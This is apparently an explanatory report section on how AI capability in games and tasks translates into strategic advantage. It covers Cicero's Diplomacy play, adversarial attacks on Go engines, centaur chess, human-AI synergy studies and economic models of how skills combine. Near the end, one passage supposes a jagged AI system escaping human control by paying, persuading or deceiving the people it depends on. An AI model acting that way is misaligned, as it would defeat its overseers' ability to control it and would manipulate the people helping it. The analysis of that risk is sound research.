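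Self-play alone is not enough for Diplomacy. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, enough self-play can in theory produce a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this guarantee disappears when players have to cooperate, because an agent that has only played copies of itself may settle on habits that human allies don't understand or accept. They had seen this even in games without talking, where a self-play program that was superhuman in two-player versions of Diplomacy did badly with several people.

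Cicero therefore learned from people as well. Meta had records of 125,261 online games, about 40,000 of them with messages. During each turn Cicero works as follows:

1. A model trained on human games predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversation so far.
2. A planner adjusts these predictions, on the assumption that players want to do well but still play roughly as people do.
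3. Cicero chooses its own best move, along with moves it would like its negotiating partner to make. Together these are its "intents".
4. A language model with 2.7 billion parameters writes a message that fits the intents.
5. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would give away something damaging.

Cicero repeats the planning every time it sends or receives a message. The planner assumes that each player i picks a policy π (a probability for each possible move) that maximises:

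> U = u(π) − λ × D(π, τ)

Here u is the expected value of the policy, D measures how far it departs from the human prediction τ, and λ sets how strongly the planner penalizes that departure. Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20%, but B's expected value is 0.1 higher. With λ at 1, the planner chooses B 22% of the time. With λ at 0.1 it chooses B 40% of the time, and at 0.02, 97%. Cicero used a smaller λ for choosing its own moves than for predicting other players' moves, which kept its predictions close to human play but let it choose stronger moves for itself.

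Connecting the parts improved Cicero's messages. When experts rated messages written for 126 situations, 76% of a plain language model's messages were consistent with the agent's plan, compared with 93% of Cicero's. Experts considered 21% of the plain model's messages high quality, compared with 37% of Cicero's.

Cicero then played 40 games anonymously in an online league with five-minute negotiations. Its average score was 25.8%, more than double the 12.4% average of its 82 opponents. It came second among the 19 players who played at least five games, and it won a tournament with 21 entrants. Bakhtin and colleagues call this human-level play, which is right, since one regular player still ranked higher.

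### How much the negotiating helped

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's success came from its planning or its conversation. In its 24 games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if everyone had been equally good. It also finished with more supply centres on average than people did with each of the seven powers.

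Cicero was much less impressive at persuasion. The researchers asked people to record their planned moves before talking, then counted an attempt as successful if the other player switched to a suggested move. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and Cicero succeeded in 10.9%. Software identified these attempts from the messages and missed some, so the comparison is more reliable than the exact rates.

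People also distrusted Cicero more than they distrusted each other. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, even though Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. The players knew that some opponents were bots and usually worked out which ones. In the original league, players weren't told during the games that they were facing a bot, and Cicero passed as a person. Its results with suspicious opponents are a more useful guide to strategic contests, because people in those contests will probably know they are dealing with an AI system.

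In another experiment, copies of Cicero played 180 games against one another with different levels of communication. The most useful kind of message added 0.2 supply centres on average, with an interval that included zero, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's messages therefore did little for it among other bots, but a silent Cicero might do worse among people, who might turn on a player that never replies.

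Cicero's design limited its diplomacy, because it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves and didn't model how a conversation might affect a relationship later in the game. Engineers still got a strong player by joining a planner to a language model, even though neither part could have played the whole game well alone. Cicero won mainly through its strength in tactics, and its persuasion was well below the human level, so an AI system may not need to beat people at every strategic skill to beat them overall.

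Cicero also depended on a large archive of human games and on parts built only for Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy*, a 2025 paper, presents a harness that lets any language model play the full game. If general models can match Cicero with such a harness, combining the necessary skills will no longer require a special engineering project for each new contest.

### Hidden weaknesses in superhuman Go engines

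An engine that plays well on average can still play terribly in some positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go engine. Training the program took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman.

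The program plays Go badly enough that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position in which KataGo fails to detect that a large group of its own stones is in danger. The program's 97% score would normally imply a lead of about 600 Elo points over KataGo, but KataGo is far stronger than the amateurs who beat the program, so no single scale can rank all three.

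Even with enough thinking time to examine 10 million positions per move, KataGo still lost 72% of games. The attack also worked against other superhuman engines that the attacking program had never practised against. Human experts learned the method and, without computer help, used it to beat several engines.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences:

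| Defence | Success of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Train KataGo on examples of the losing positions | up to 92% |
| Alternate attack and defence for nine rounds | 81%, with less than 5% of the defender's training computation |
| Build a strong engine on a different type of neural network | 78% |

The defences worked well against attacks the engines had already been exposed to. KataGo's developer, for instance, trained it until the original attacker never won. But Tseng and colleagues could always train another attacker that won, usually with a variation that a human player could easily handle. Deeper search helped in some cases: the attacker that won 81% of its games against the engine after the nine rounds won only 4% when the engine searched eight times as many positions.

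They suspect that self-play is partly responsible. An engine that practises only against copies of itself may rarely meet the positions it misjudges. Strategic contests could expose a similar gap, because an AI system trained in simulations would face people looking for situations it has never seen.

The attackers had one large advantage, which was that they could query a fixed copy of the engine as often as they liked. A rival might get similar access to a commercial AI system but not to a secret one, and the owner of either could keep changing it. This is a reason to let the human teams in the business contests described earlier practise against the AI system for several months first.

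A system with an 80% chance of winning each contest has about an 80% chance of winning at least 15 out of 20, but only if the results are independent. If there is a 30% chance that one team finds a reusable trick and tells the others, and this would make 15 wins impossible, the chance of at least 15 wins falls to 0.7 × 80%, or about 56%.

### How games mislead

Games have fixed rules. A chess engine can compute exactly what every legal move does, so it can search many moves ahead without making errors about the position. Searching far ahead is much less useful to a company planning a price cut, because it has to guess at each step what its rival will do, such as match the price, complain to a regulator or hire away its head of sales.

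Scoring in games is also immediate and complete. In Go, the result is known as soon as the game ends, and winning is all that matters. In most real contests, people have to choose a measure of success, and a system may score well on it without doing what they wanted. *AI Finds A Way* points out that the same search for high scores produces both brilliant moves and this kind of cheating.

Practice is much easier to get in games than in real life. Cicero's league games took about two hours each, and its training data covered 125,261 games. No archive of real takeovers or peace talks comes close in size or includes every private message. The fixed rules, quick scores and easy practice in games all suggest that AI will take longer to master real strategy than a comparable game, unless developers can build very good simulations.

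The base rate from games may err in the opposite direction because players can't carry resources from one game to the next. They can gain territory in Diplomacy or build an army in StarCraft, but they lose it all when the game ends. A chess engine starts every game with 16 pieces, however many games it has won. A company that wins a market can spend the profits on winning the next one, so its gains compound, and chess ratings don't measure that effect.

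## Measure what people still add to AI

The best chess engines have far higher ratings than the best people, but those ratings don't show whether an engine would play better with a person's help. This matters for strategic advantage because an AI system's opponents will be organised groups with AI tools of their own.

If an AI system does better with a person's help, the person is supplying something the system lacks. Suppose a system wins 60% of negotiations alone and 70% with a human adviser. The extra ten points show that the system lacks some skill, even if nobody has a test for it. A tester could then limit the adviser to one job at a time, such as judging whether the other side is bluffing, to find out which skill is missing.

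Measuring what people still add to an AI system requires comparing a person-AI team with the AI alone. A calculator makes a child much better at multiplication, but the child adds nothing to the calculator. This is augmentation, which means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy means that the two do better together than either does alone, and only synergy is evidence of a gap in the AI's skills.

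The writer Gwern, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, calls a superhuman system "ultrahuman" once nobody can improve its results. Chess has the longest record of the period between superhuman and ultrahuman play.

### Centaur chess

Garry Kasparov proposed that people and computers should play chess as partners, and he tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in 1998. Each player used a computer running chess software during the games. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, recalls that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. With computers they drew 3–3, and he concluded that the machines had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics. Since both sides paired a person with a computer, the match couldn't show whether either man played better with his software than it would have played alone.

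Freestyle tournaments made that comparison possible. Teams could use any number of people and computers, and an engine could also play alone. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these online events, called the PAL/CSS tournaments, between 2005 and 2008.

Teams that included people did very well in the first Freestyle chess tournament. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* reports that six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players working with computers. Two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, did not reach the quarter-finals.

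The winners, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, were untitled amateurs from New Hampshire with US ratings of 1685 and 1381, and they used three ordinary computers. They explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually picked no more than three candidate moves, from experience or from the engines' suggestions. Each of them analysed different lines, and then they compared the most promising ones on different engines, whose habits they knew well. Their decisive win was against a grandmaster, and Stephen had tested its opening in hundreds of engine games. At one point in that win, almost every engine ranked a pawn move first, but they moved the queen to hinder what they saw as their opponent's only sensible plan.

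Kasparov famously concluded from this that a weak human with a machine and a better process beats a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, a strong human with a machine and a worse process. One tournament is thin evidence for such a general claim. Cramton and Stephen were also weak only at chess; they were experts at running engines.

Engines with powerful hardware soon did better. A team driven by Hydra won the second event (ChessBase, 2006, *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*). In 2007, a 32-processor machine playing alone won the qualifier for the sixth event (Nickel, *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*). But it finished sixth in the final, which a team of two people and their engine won (Nickel, 2007, *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*).

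The computer chess expert Kenneth Regan compared the quality of the moves instead of the results. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), he compared 850 performances from the eight freestyle events with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He checked the moves with a newer engine, Stockfish 4, and ranked the performances by how often they matched its preferred move. If people made no difference, each group should have taken about half of the top 100 places, but freestyle teams took 85.

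The teams did not quite match the computers on average error, which measures how much worse the chosen moves were than Stockfish's choice, perhaps because they usually found the best move but occasionally made a serious mistake. The comparison was also a little unfair to the teams, because the computers that did best on this measure had played with longer time limits. The top 100 is only the best 6% of performances, so the teams' 85 places show how good the best teams were but don't measure what a typical person added.

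### How the human contribution shrank

By 2013 it was unclear whether people still helped. Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?* (2013) lists four things they had contributed:

- steering the engine away from unpromising lines
- noticing where engines disagreed and having them look deeper
- managing the clock
- preparing traps for an opposing engine's stored openings

Better engines made most of these harder. Disagreements between engines were still useful, but people had to search deeper to find serious ones, and it was harder to tell which engine to trust.

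The time limit also mattered. In 2008 the best teams were still stronger than engines at 90 minutes a game. Five years later some players doubted that this was still true, although they thought people still helped in games that allowed a day per move. In games lasting a minute or less, people had stopped being useful long before.

A 2014 tournament tested this directly, at 90 minutes a game plus 15 seconds a move. After 18 of 29 rounds, centaurs had won 24 games against engines playing alone, drawn 59 and lost 13 (Nickel, 2014, *The Freestyle Battle 2014*). They had scored 55.7% of the points, equivalent to a lead of about 40 Elo points. But they had played White, which moves first, in 54 of the 96 games. With an equal split of White and Black, their lead would have been about 30 points. Even without this correction, the 95% interval for their score runs from just under 50% to 62%, so their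 lead may have been luck.

Powerful hardware could apparently make up for the lack of a human partner. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran a private chess engine on very powerful computers, and it scored 50% in 30 games against centaurs, which are teams of a human and an engine.

Some centaurs also failed to use the advantages they had. In one game, Erdogan Günes traded pieces in a position that several engines evaluated as drawn. His opponent had noticed that another engine was analyzing an attack for Günes, and later analysis showed that the attack would have won. Stockfish took three minutes to find it, while a rival engine took 80 minutes to show even a slight advantage. Günes would have found the win by comparing more engines for longer, but he trusted the ones he had.

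Software has since taken over part of that job. Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* describes a program that combines up to ten versions of an AI player, each trained for a different strategy, and switches to another when one gets stuck, without a person choosing between them. The combined program played better than AlphaZero alone.

### Why draws don't settle the question

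In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, so people have far more time to contribute. In 2015, draws already made up 80% to 90% of games in the top events (ChessBase's *Correspondence Chess*, 2015). Since then, wins have almost disappeared.

Reports from the International Correspondence Chess Federation confirm this. The 33rd world championship final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025, produced 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins resulted from the sudden death of one player, the former champion A.S. Dronov (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The ten players who received those wins had drawn all their other games, and they shared the title. In the 15-player 34th final, 54% of the games (about 57 of 105) had finished by late August 2026, all of them in draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

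So about 183 games in a row had ended without anyone winning by better play. The draws alone can't show that people no longer add anything, for two reasons.

Chess is probably a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so the better side usually can't beat an opponent who avoids one, just as a strong student can't score above 100% on an easy test. Jon Edwards, a correspondence world champion, has described spending 38 moves forcing an opponent to advance a single pawn, a plan he thought no computer would find. If he was right, he contributed something his engine would not have, but the game was still a draw.

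The championship also has no engine-only player for comparison. Every player is a person using an engine, so the games would be drawn whether people added nothing or a lot to both sides.

A better test would enter some engines without human help, on equal hardware, and start each game from a position in which one side is already ahead. Engine championships use such positions because engines can still beat each other from them, according to contributors to the forum thread *ELO rating*. The correspondence federation has begun an experimental event that uses them too, according to a contributor to Uski's thread *ICCF tries to value draws*. That should produce more wins, but it won't measure the human contribution unless some of the players are engines alone.

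People can make an engine's play worse. *ELO rating* discusses a correspondence game that one player lost by choosing a move that even a weak engine rejects almost immediately.

### Three periods and a fixed budget

*Cyborg Periods*, a 2023 forum post based mostly on ideas from the researcher Jan Kulveit, divides the history of any field into three stages. A commenter adds a test, which is to ask how best to divide $1,000 between people and AI on a project.

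| Period | Who does best | Best use of $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | People, perhaps with a little help from AI | All on people |
| Cyborg | People and AI together | Some on each |
| AI | AI, with people adding almost nothing or doing harm | All on AI |

In the cyborg period, neither share should fall to zero even if the price of people or AI changed tenfold. The post placed company leadership in the human period, programming in the cyborg period and chess in the AI period. Fields move between periods at different times, and some might never reach the AI period. The same test can apply to AI research, where people still do part of the work.

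The budget test accounts for cost, unlike a simple comparison of a team with an AI system. Suppose $1,000 of computing gives a project a 70% chance of success. Spending $100 of that money on an hour of an expert's time instead raises the chance to 76%, so the expert is worth paying. A year later, spending the full $1,000 on a new model gives a 90% chance. The expert is as good as before and the hour is still useful, but the $100 of computing it replaces would now help more, so hiring the expert lowers the chance to 89%. The AI period has therefore begun for this project.

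A person with a chess engine is sure to be at least as strong as the engine only if they know when to leave it alone. One commenter argued that the person can never be weaker, because they can always play the engine's move. But if a person's advice is worse than the AI's 99.9% of the time and nobody can identify the other 0.1%, listening to it does harm. Another commenter guessed that spending $1 million on computing would now improve a correspondence player's results more than the best human partner could. If so, chess is in the AI period for most practical purposes, even if people still add a little.

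Participation in correspondence chess is a poor measure of whether chess has entered the AI period, though another suggestion was that the period would begin when correspondence chess became so dull that people stopped playing it. In the federation's records, entries for the preliminary round of the world championship rose from 180 to 221 in 2026, while every completed game in the final was drawn.

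Most projects need someone to set their purpose, which complicates the test. A person who explains what they want is valuable even when AI does all the work, and it is unclear from the comment which period this case belongs to. A forecaster looking for gaps in an AI system should fix the goal in advance and count only the help people give in reaching it.

There is little evidence about how long a cyborg period lasts. Gwern claimed in 2018 that no useful combination of person and machine would last more than ten years (avturchin, 2018, *Gwern about centaurs*). Chess doesn't clearly support that limit, because centaurs may still have been slightly ahead of engines in 2014, 16 years after León. One reader objected that nobody should generalise from board games to everything people do, and Gwern replied that the champions of centaur chess had done so first. The objection weakens arguments from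 chess on both sides. AI now improves faster than chess engines did, which could make the period much shorter, but people could stay useful for longer in jobs that depend on trust or legal authority.

### What controlled experiments have found

Other fields have no tournaments, but researchers have run many experiments that compare people, AI systems and the two together. The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023.

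The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

> g = c × (team's average − comparison average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is calculated from scores within the groups, and c is a correction, slightly below 1, that matters mainly for small samples. Augmentation compares people working with AI to people working alone, while synergy compares them to whichever of the person and the AI did better alone. If the standard deviation is 10 points and people alone average 60, an augmentation of 0.53 would mean that people with AI average about 65, better than roughly 70% of people working alone.

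In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published *AutoAnalysis*, an update that covers only generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code). AI agents searched for studies, read them and extracted the numbers. They found 420 suitable papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Synergy | −0.23 | −0.35 |
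| 95% interval for synergy | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Results behind the synergy figure | 370 | 171 |
| Experiments behind the synergy figure | 106 | 54 |

AI therefore helped people in both analyses, but people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The intervals for synergy overlap substantially, so the fall from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that combining people with AI has become less useful.

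The average conceals a large difference. In the 2024 analysis, synergy was +0.46 when people were better than the AI alone and −0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments used the same design for two tasks with very different results:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

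In nearly all the experiments, a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. People who were barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews had no good way to judge when to overrule the AI.

This pattern makes it harder to use synergy to track AI progress. As AI gets better at a task, synergy may turn negative because people can no longer pick out its mistakes, even if an expert would still catch some of them.

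### Dividing the work

Another way to combine people and AI is to give them different parts of a task. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 analysis divided the task this way in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they provide little evidence either way.

The 2026 update found that augmentation and synergy were higher when people and AI divided the work. These teams may still have done worse than the better partner working alone, since a rise in synergy from −0.4 to −0.1 would also count as higher. The researchers tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and those features often occurred together, so something else about the experiments may explain the result. The update also found greater augmentation when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect.

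The idea is still plausible, because dividing the work avoids the problem in the hotel reviews of having to decide case by case whom to believe. Cramton and Stephen did something similar when they chose which lines to examine and left the calculation to their engines.

### How far to trust the averages

The update calculates its synergy figure from fewer than a tenth of its 1,955 results because few researchers had tested the AI alone, and those who did may have studied unusual tasks. Removing eight outliers from the 54 experiments moved the figure from −0.35 to −0.20, which is still clearly negative. The augmentation figure comes from many more experiments, but the smaller experiments reported larger effects, which can be a sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

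Results also differed far more between experiments than chance would explain. An average of −0.35 is therefore a poor prediction for any particular team.

The baseline for synergy is also slightly too demanding, because it uses the higher of the two separate scores, which tends to be the luckier one. If a person, an AI system and the two together were all equally good, and chance moved each average up or down by about 0.15 standard deviations, the team would appear to have a synergy of about −0.08. This could account for some of the measured loss but probably not most of it.

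The automation may have introduced further errors. An auditing agent from a different company's model family agreed with 90% of the screening decisions in a sample, and with 83% of those made after reading the full papers. It found no wrong numbers in the results from 30 papers. But the human checks were small, and the researchers did them themselves.

The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably contains few results from the latest models. Both analyses also leave out tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone, where combining the two would be most valuable.

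### Groups that beat both people and AI

A study of medical diagnosis led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development found clear synergy between people and AI. According to Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the researchers compared over 40,000 diagnoses from medical professionals and five AI models, using more than 2,100 written cases with known answers. They combined these diagnoses to simulate different kinds of groups.

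Groups of AI models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI, and adding just one AI model to a human group, or one person to an AI group, also helped. When the AI models were wrong, a person often knew the answer. The researchers concluded that people and AI make different kinds of mistakes, which tend to cancel out.

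A person can be more useful to a group of AI models than another equally accurate model, because models trained on similar data may share many mistakes. Suppose three diagnosticians are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions. A majority vote is right 78% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 70% of the time if they always make the same mistakes.

But this advantage can disappear as AI improves. If one of the three is an AI system that is right 95% of the time and the other two are still at 70%, a majority vote is right only 89% of the time, so the group would do better to follow the AI. If votes are weighted in the best possible way and mistakes are unrelated, the group should overrule the AI only when at least four of these people agree against it. A large organisation could therefore still correct an AI system that none of its members could correct alone.

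The study has important limits. The groups were simulated, so their members never had to persuade one another or decide whom to trust. The cases were text only, with no patients to examine, and they tested only diagnosis, which is one part of treatment. The models were from the generation of ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3, and newer ones may make fewer errors for people to correct. Still, the study shows that people can know things an AI system gets wrong even when ordinary teamwork would not reveal that knowledge.

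### What negative synergy implies

Negative synergy means that the better partner alone would have done better, on whatever the experiment measured, than the person and AI together. The better partner was sometimes the person, so the finding is not a general argument for replacing people with AI. The measured results may also leave out good reasons to keep a person involved, such as legal responsibility or protection against a rare disaster.

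Negative synergy also doesn't show that the AI has no gaps. The person may have known something the AI didn't but used it badly, as Günes did in 2014. Most of these experiments also tested individuals on short tasks, whereas a government or a company can train its staff and change a process that isn't working. The best freestyle teams had practised with their engines for years.

Positive synergy is therefore much stronger evidence than negative synergy. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a negotiating system has a gap people could fill. If the gap exists, an ordinary experiment has only a 30% chance of finding synergy, because people often use AI badly. If there is no gap, the experiment has a 5% chance of finding synergy by accident. A positive result should raise the forecaster's estimate from 50% to 86%, but a negative one should lower it only to 42%.

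A better experiment would make a negative result more informative. If practised teams with a sensible division of work had an 80% chance of revealing a real gap, finding no synergy would lower the estimate to 17%.

The experiment should also include a version that replaces the person with another AI model or with extra computing of equal cost. If this brings the same improvement, the system had a gap, but its owner can close it without people. A gap that only people can fill is better evidence that the system would struggle alone. It is weaker evidence that the owner would struggle, since the owner can employ people.

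## Model how separate skills combine

People can fill some of an AI system's gaps, but how much that helps depends on how the skills work together. A missing skill may slow the system a little or ruin the whole plan. A forecaster therefore needs a combination rule, a formula that turns the levels of separate skills into a result for a stated goal. Engineers and economists have developed several such rules, and the same skill profile can lead to very different forecast dates depending on which one applies.

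### Slow steps limit speed

The simplest rule, Amdahl's law, covers a job in which AI speeds up one part and leaves the rest as slow as before. Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*, made the argument about computers with many processors, which can share out some parts of a program but not others. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

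> 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Speeding up 90% of the work a hundredfold makes the whole job only about 9.2 times faster. A job that used to take 100 hours now takes 10.9, and 10 of those are spent on the part that AI can't do. Doubling the AI's speed would raise the overall speedup only to 9.6 times. Extending the AI to another 5% of the work instead would raise it to 16.8 times.

The economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that each of us has about 100 million times as many transistors on our desk as people had in the 1970s, but we aren't 100 million times more productive. Someone still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) considers what a forecaster in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing would become. Many would probably have expected most workers to become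 obsolete, but the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, which can make it too pessimistic. An organisation could spend 10 hours on the human part and 90 on the AI part, and do about 90 times as much work in those 100 hours as it used to. That helps only if the extra work is useful. A company could compare 100 times as many takeover targets before making an offer, but the extra comparisons would probably soon stop improving its choice.

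### One mistake can ruin the result

Amdahl's law is about time and ignores mistakes. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any of several tasks damages the whole product. The name refers to the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the simplest version, each step either works or ruins everything, so the chances of success multiply:

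> chance of success = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a plan has 20 independent steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds 95% of the time, the plan works only 36% of the time. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the plan works 82% of the time. If one of those steps depends on a weaker skill and succeeds only 50% of the time, the plan works 41% of the time.

Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that most real jobs work this way, since a drummer who is on the beat only most of the time isn't good enough. But the rule underestimates success when the system can notice a mistake and try again. With one retry after every failed step, the twenty-step plan would succeed 95% of the time instead of 36%, or 59% if the system noticed only half its failures.

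The economist Garett Jones, in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, contrasts O-ring jobs with "foolproof" ones, in which two mediocre workers achieve as much as one excellent worker. In foolproof work, the owner of a mediocre AI system can compensate by running more copies. Searching a rival's public filings is close to foolproof, but negotiating a treaty isn't, because a second mediocre negotiator can't easily repair the damage if the first one insults the other side.

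Automation can also improve the work that people keep. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. Suppose the worker has ten hours for two tasks, and each hour adds 10 percentage points to a task's quality. Spending five hours on each gives an overall quality of 50% × 50%, or 25%. If a machine does one task at 40% quality, the worker can spend all ten hours on the other and bring it to 100%. Overall quality then rises to 40%, even though the machine does its task worse than the worker did. Human teams can therefore become stronger opponents by giving AI their routine work so their leaders can concentrate on negotiation and planning.

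### How easily one skill can replace another

Strength in one skill sometimes makes up for weakness in another. Economists describe this with a formula called constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. For two skills at levels x₁ and x₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, it is:

> result = (w₁x₁^ρ + w₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one skill can replace the other. Suppose a system has skills of 100 and 1, with equal weights:

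| Elasticity σ | How the skills combine | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | Either skill fully replaces the other | 50.5 |
| 1 | The skills multiply, and the result is the square root | 10 |
| 0.5 | The strong skill makes up for very little | 2 |
| 0 | Only the weaker skill counts | 1 |

(At 0, at 1 and at infinity, the table gives the limit that the formula approaches.)

An organised team with both skills at 20 would score 20 in every row, losing to the uneven system in the first row and beating it in the other three. The two tie when the elasticity, σ, is about 1.4, so a forecaster needs to know whether σ is above or below that to predict which would win.

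Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks in the US economy. They base this on studies of how easily machines and other capital replace labour. One review of those studies found an average of 0.3, and recent papers give 0.4 to 0.7, which they treat as an upper limit for tasks. They also note that computers' share of business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. We would expect this fall if the elasticity were below 1, because computing loses value as it becomes plentiful and everything it works with stays scarce. At 0.3, the system with skills of 100 and 1 would score 1.35, and raising its better skill to a million would add almost nothing.

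Tasks that hold back the rest this way are called weak links. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead improves like the computer industry, growth explodes, but not until about 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to the weight economists give to weak links. But the two sides also disagree about when automation will happen. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even when machines eventually take over every task, they take over the last ones slowly. On the other side, Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040,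 compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation to come earlier.

An elasticity for the whole economy is a weak guide to strategic contests, because an economy has to produce food, housing and care, while a contestant only has to beat its opponent and can often avoid what it does badly. CES also requires scores with a true zero, such as contracts won per month. It doesn't work with Elo ratings or z-scores, since a chess player rated 3000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1500.

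### Ways around a gap

A weak skill limits the result only if nothing else can make up for it. Sometimes a tool can, as when saved notes stood in for memory on ARC-AGI-3. Engineers can also combine specialised systems, as in Cicero, which pairs a planner with a language model.

Another option is to reorganise the work so that the weak step matters less. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps. In the model, a person can check AI's work after each step, or let AI do several steps in a row and check only the last. Having fewer checks can make it worth giving AI a step that a person does better.

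Suppose writing a report takes three steps. A check takes a person 20 minutes, whether it covers one step or all three, and the AI redoes all the checked work whenever a check fails. The AI gets the first and last steps right 90% of the time but the middle one 60% of the time, while a person can do the middle step in 25 minutes. If we consider the middle step alone, the person should do it, because checking the AI's attempts would take 33 minutes on average. The three steps would then take about 69 minutes of human time. But if the AI does all three before anyone checks, each attempt succeeds 49% of the time, so checking takes 41 minutes on average.

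Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by matching lists of job tasks to Anthropic's data on how people use AI. Steps done by AI came in unbroken runs more often than chance would produce. Among similar steps in different jobs, AI was also more likely to do those whose neighbouring steps it did. A language model had put many of the tasks in order, but the results also held for business processes documented by practitioners. The data can't rule out other explanations, such as firms adopting AI one department at a time.

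This method depends on a quick and reliable final check. A person can check a finished report in 20 minutes, but nobody can check a five-year strategy that quickly.

The remaining option is to hire people. The 12 medical reviews GPT-4.1 reproduced in two days would normally have taken about 12 work-years, according to One Useful Thing. The steps the model couldn't do caused less than 1% of the errors, but someone still had to handle them. Hiring worked well because the human part was so small. If people had to do 10% of the work at their usual speed, Amdahl's law would limit the speedup to tenfold.

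Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system might be less likely to escape human control, because it would depend on people for the tasks it does poorly. This dependence is reassuring only if those people know what they are helping with and can refuse. A system working against its owner would have to get their help by paying, persuading or deceiving them.

Workarounds can also fail, especially when an opponent is trying to break them. If a plan relies on four workarounds that each hold 95% of the time, all four hold only 81% of the time.

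### Choosing among models

An owner with several AI models can also send each task to the model that does it best, which engineers call routing. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, estimated how much perfect routing could add. They ran 21 models ten times each on 16 benchmarks covering coding, medicine, reasoning and other subjects.

| Method | Average accuracy | Reported cut in errors |
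|---|---|---|
| Best single model on each benchmark | 82.4% | – |
| Ideal choice of model for each question | 88.8% | 54% |
| Ten tries by every model, with a perfect judge | 95.2% | 82% |

The 54% is an average across benchmarks, in which tests with hardly any errors left count as much as hard ones. On one set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 94% to 99%, an 83% cut in errors. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests longer practical tasks on a computer, accuracy rose from 40.8% to 49.0%, a 14% cut. The average error rate across all 16 benchmarks fell from 17.6% to 11.2%, or by about 36%.

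That gain is an upper limit, because the ideal router uses each model's true chance of success on every question, while a real one must estimate it from the question's wording. Fowler and colleagues corrected for luck, which can make routing look much better than it is. For example, if all 21 models had a 50% chance on a question, the luckiest would get about 79% of its ten tries right, but choosing it would bring no benefit.

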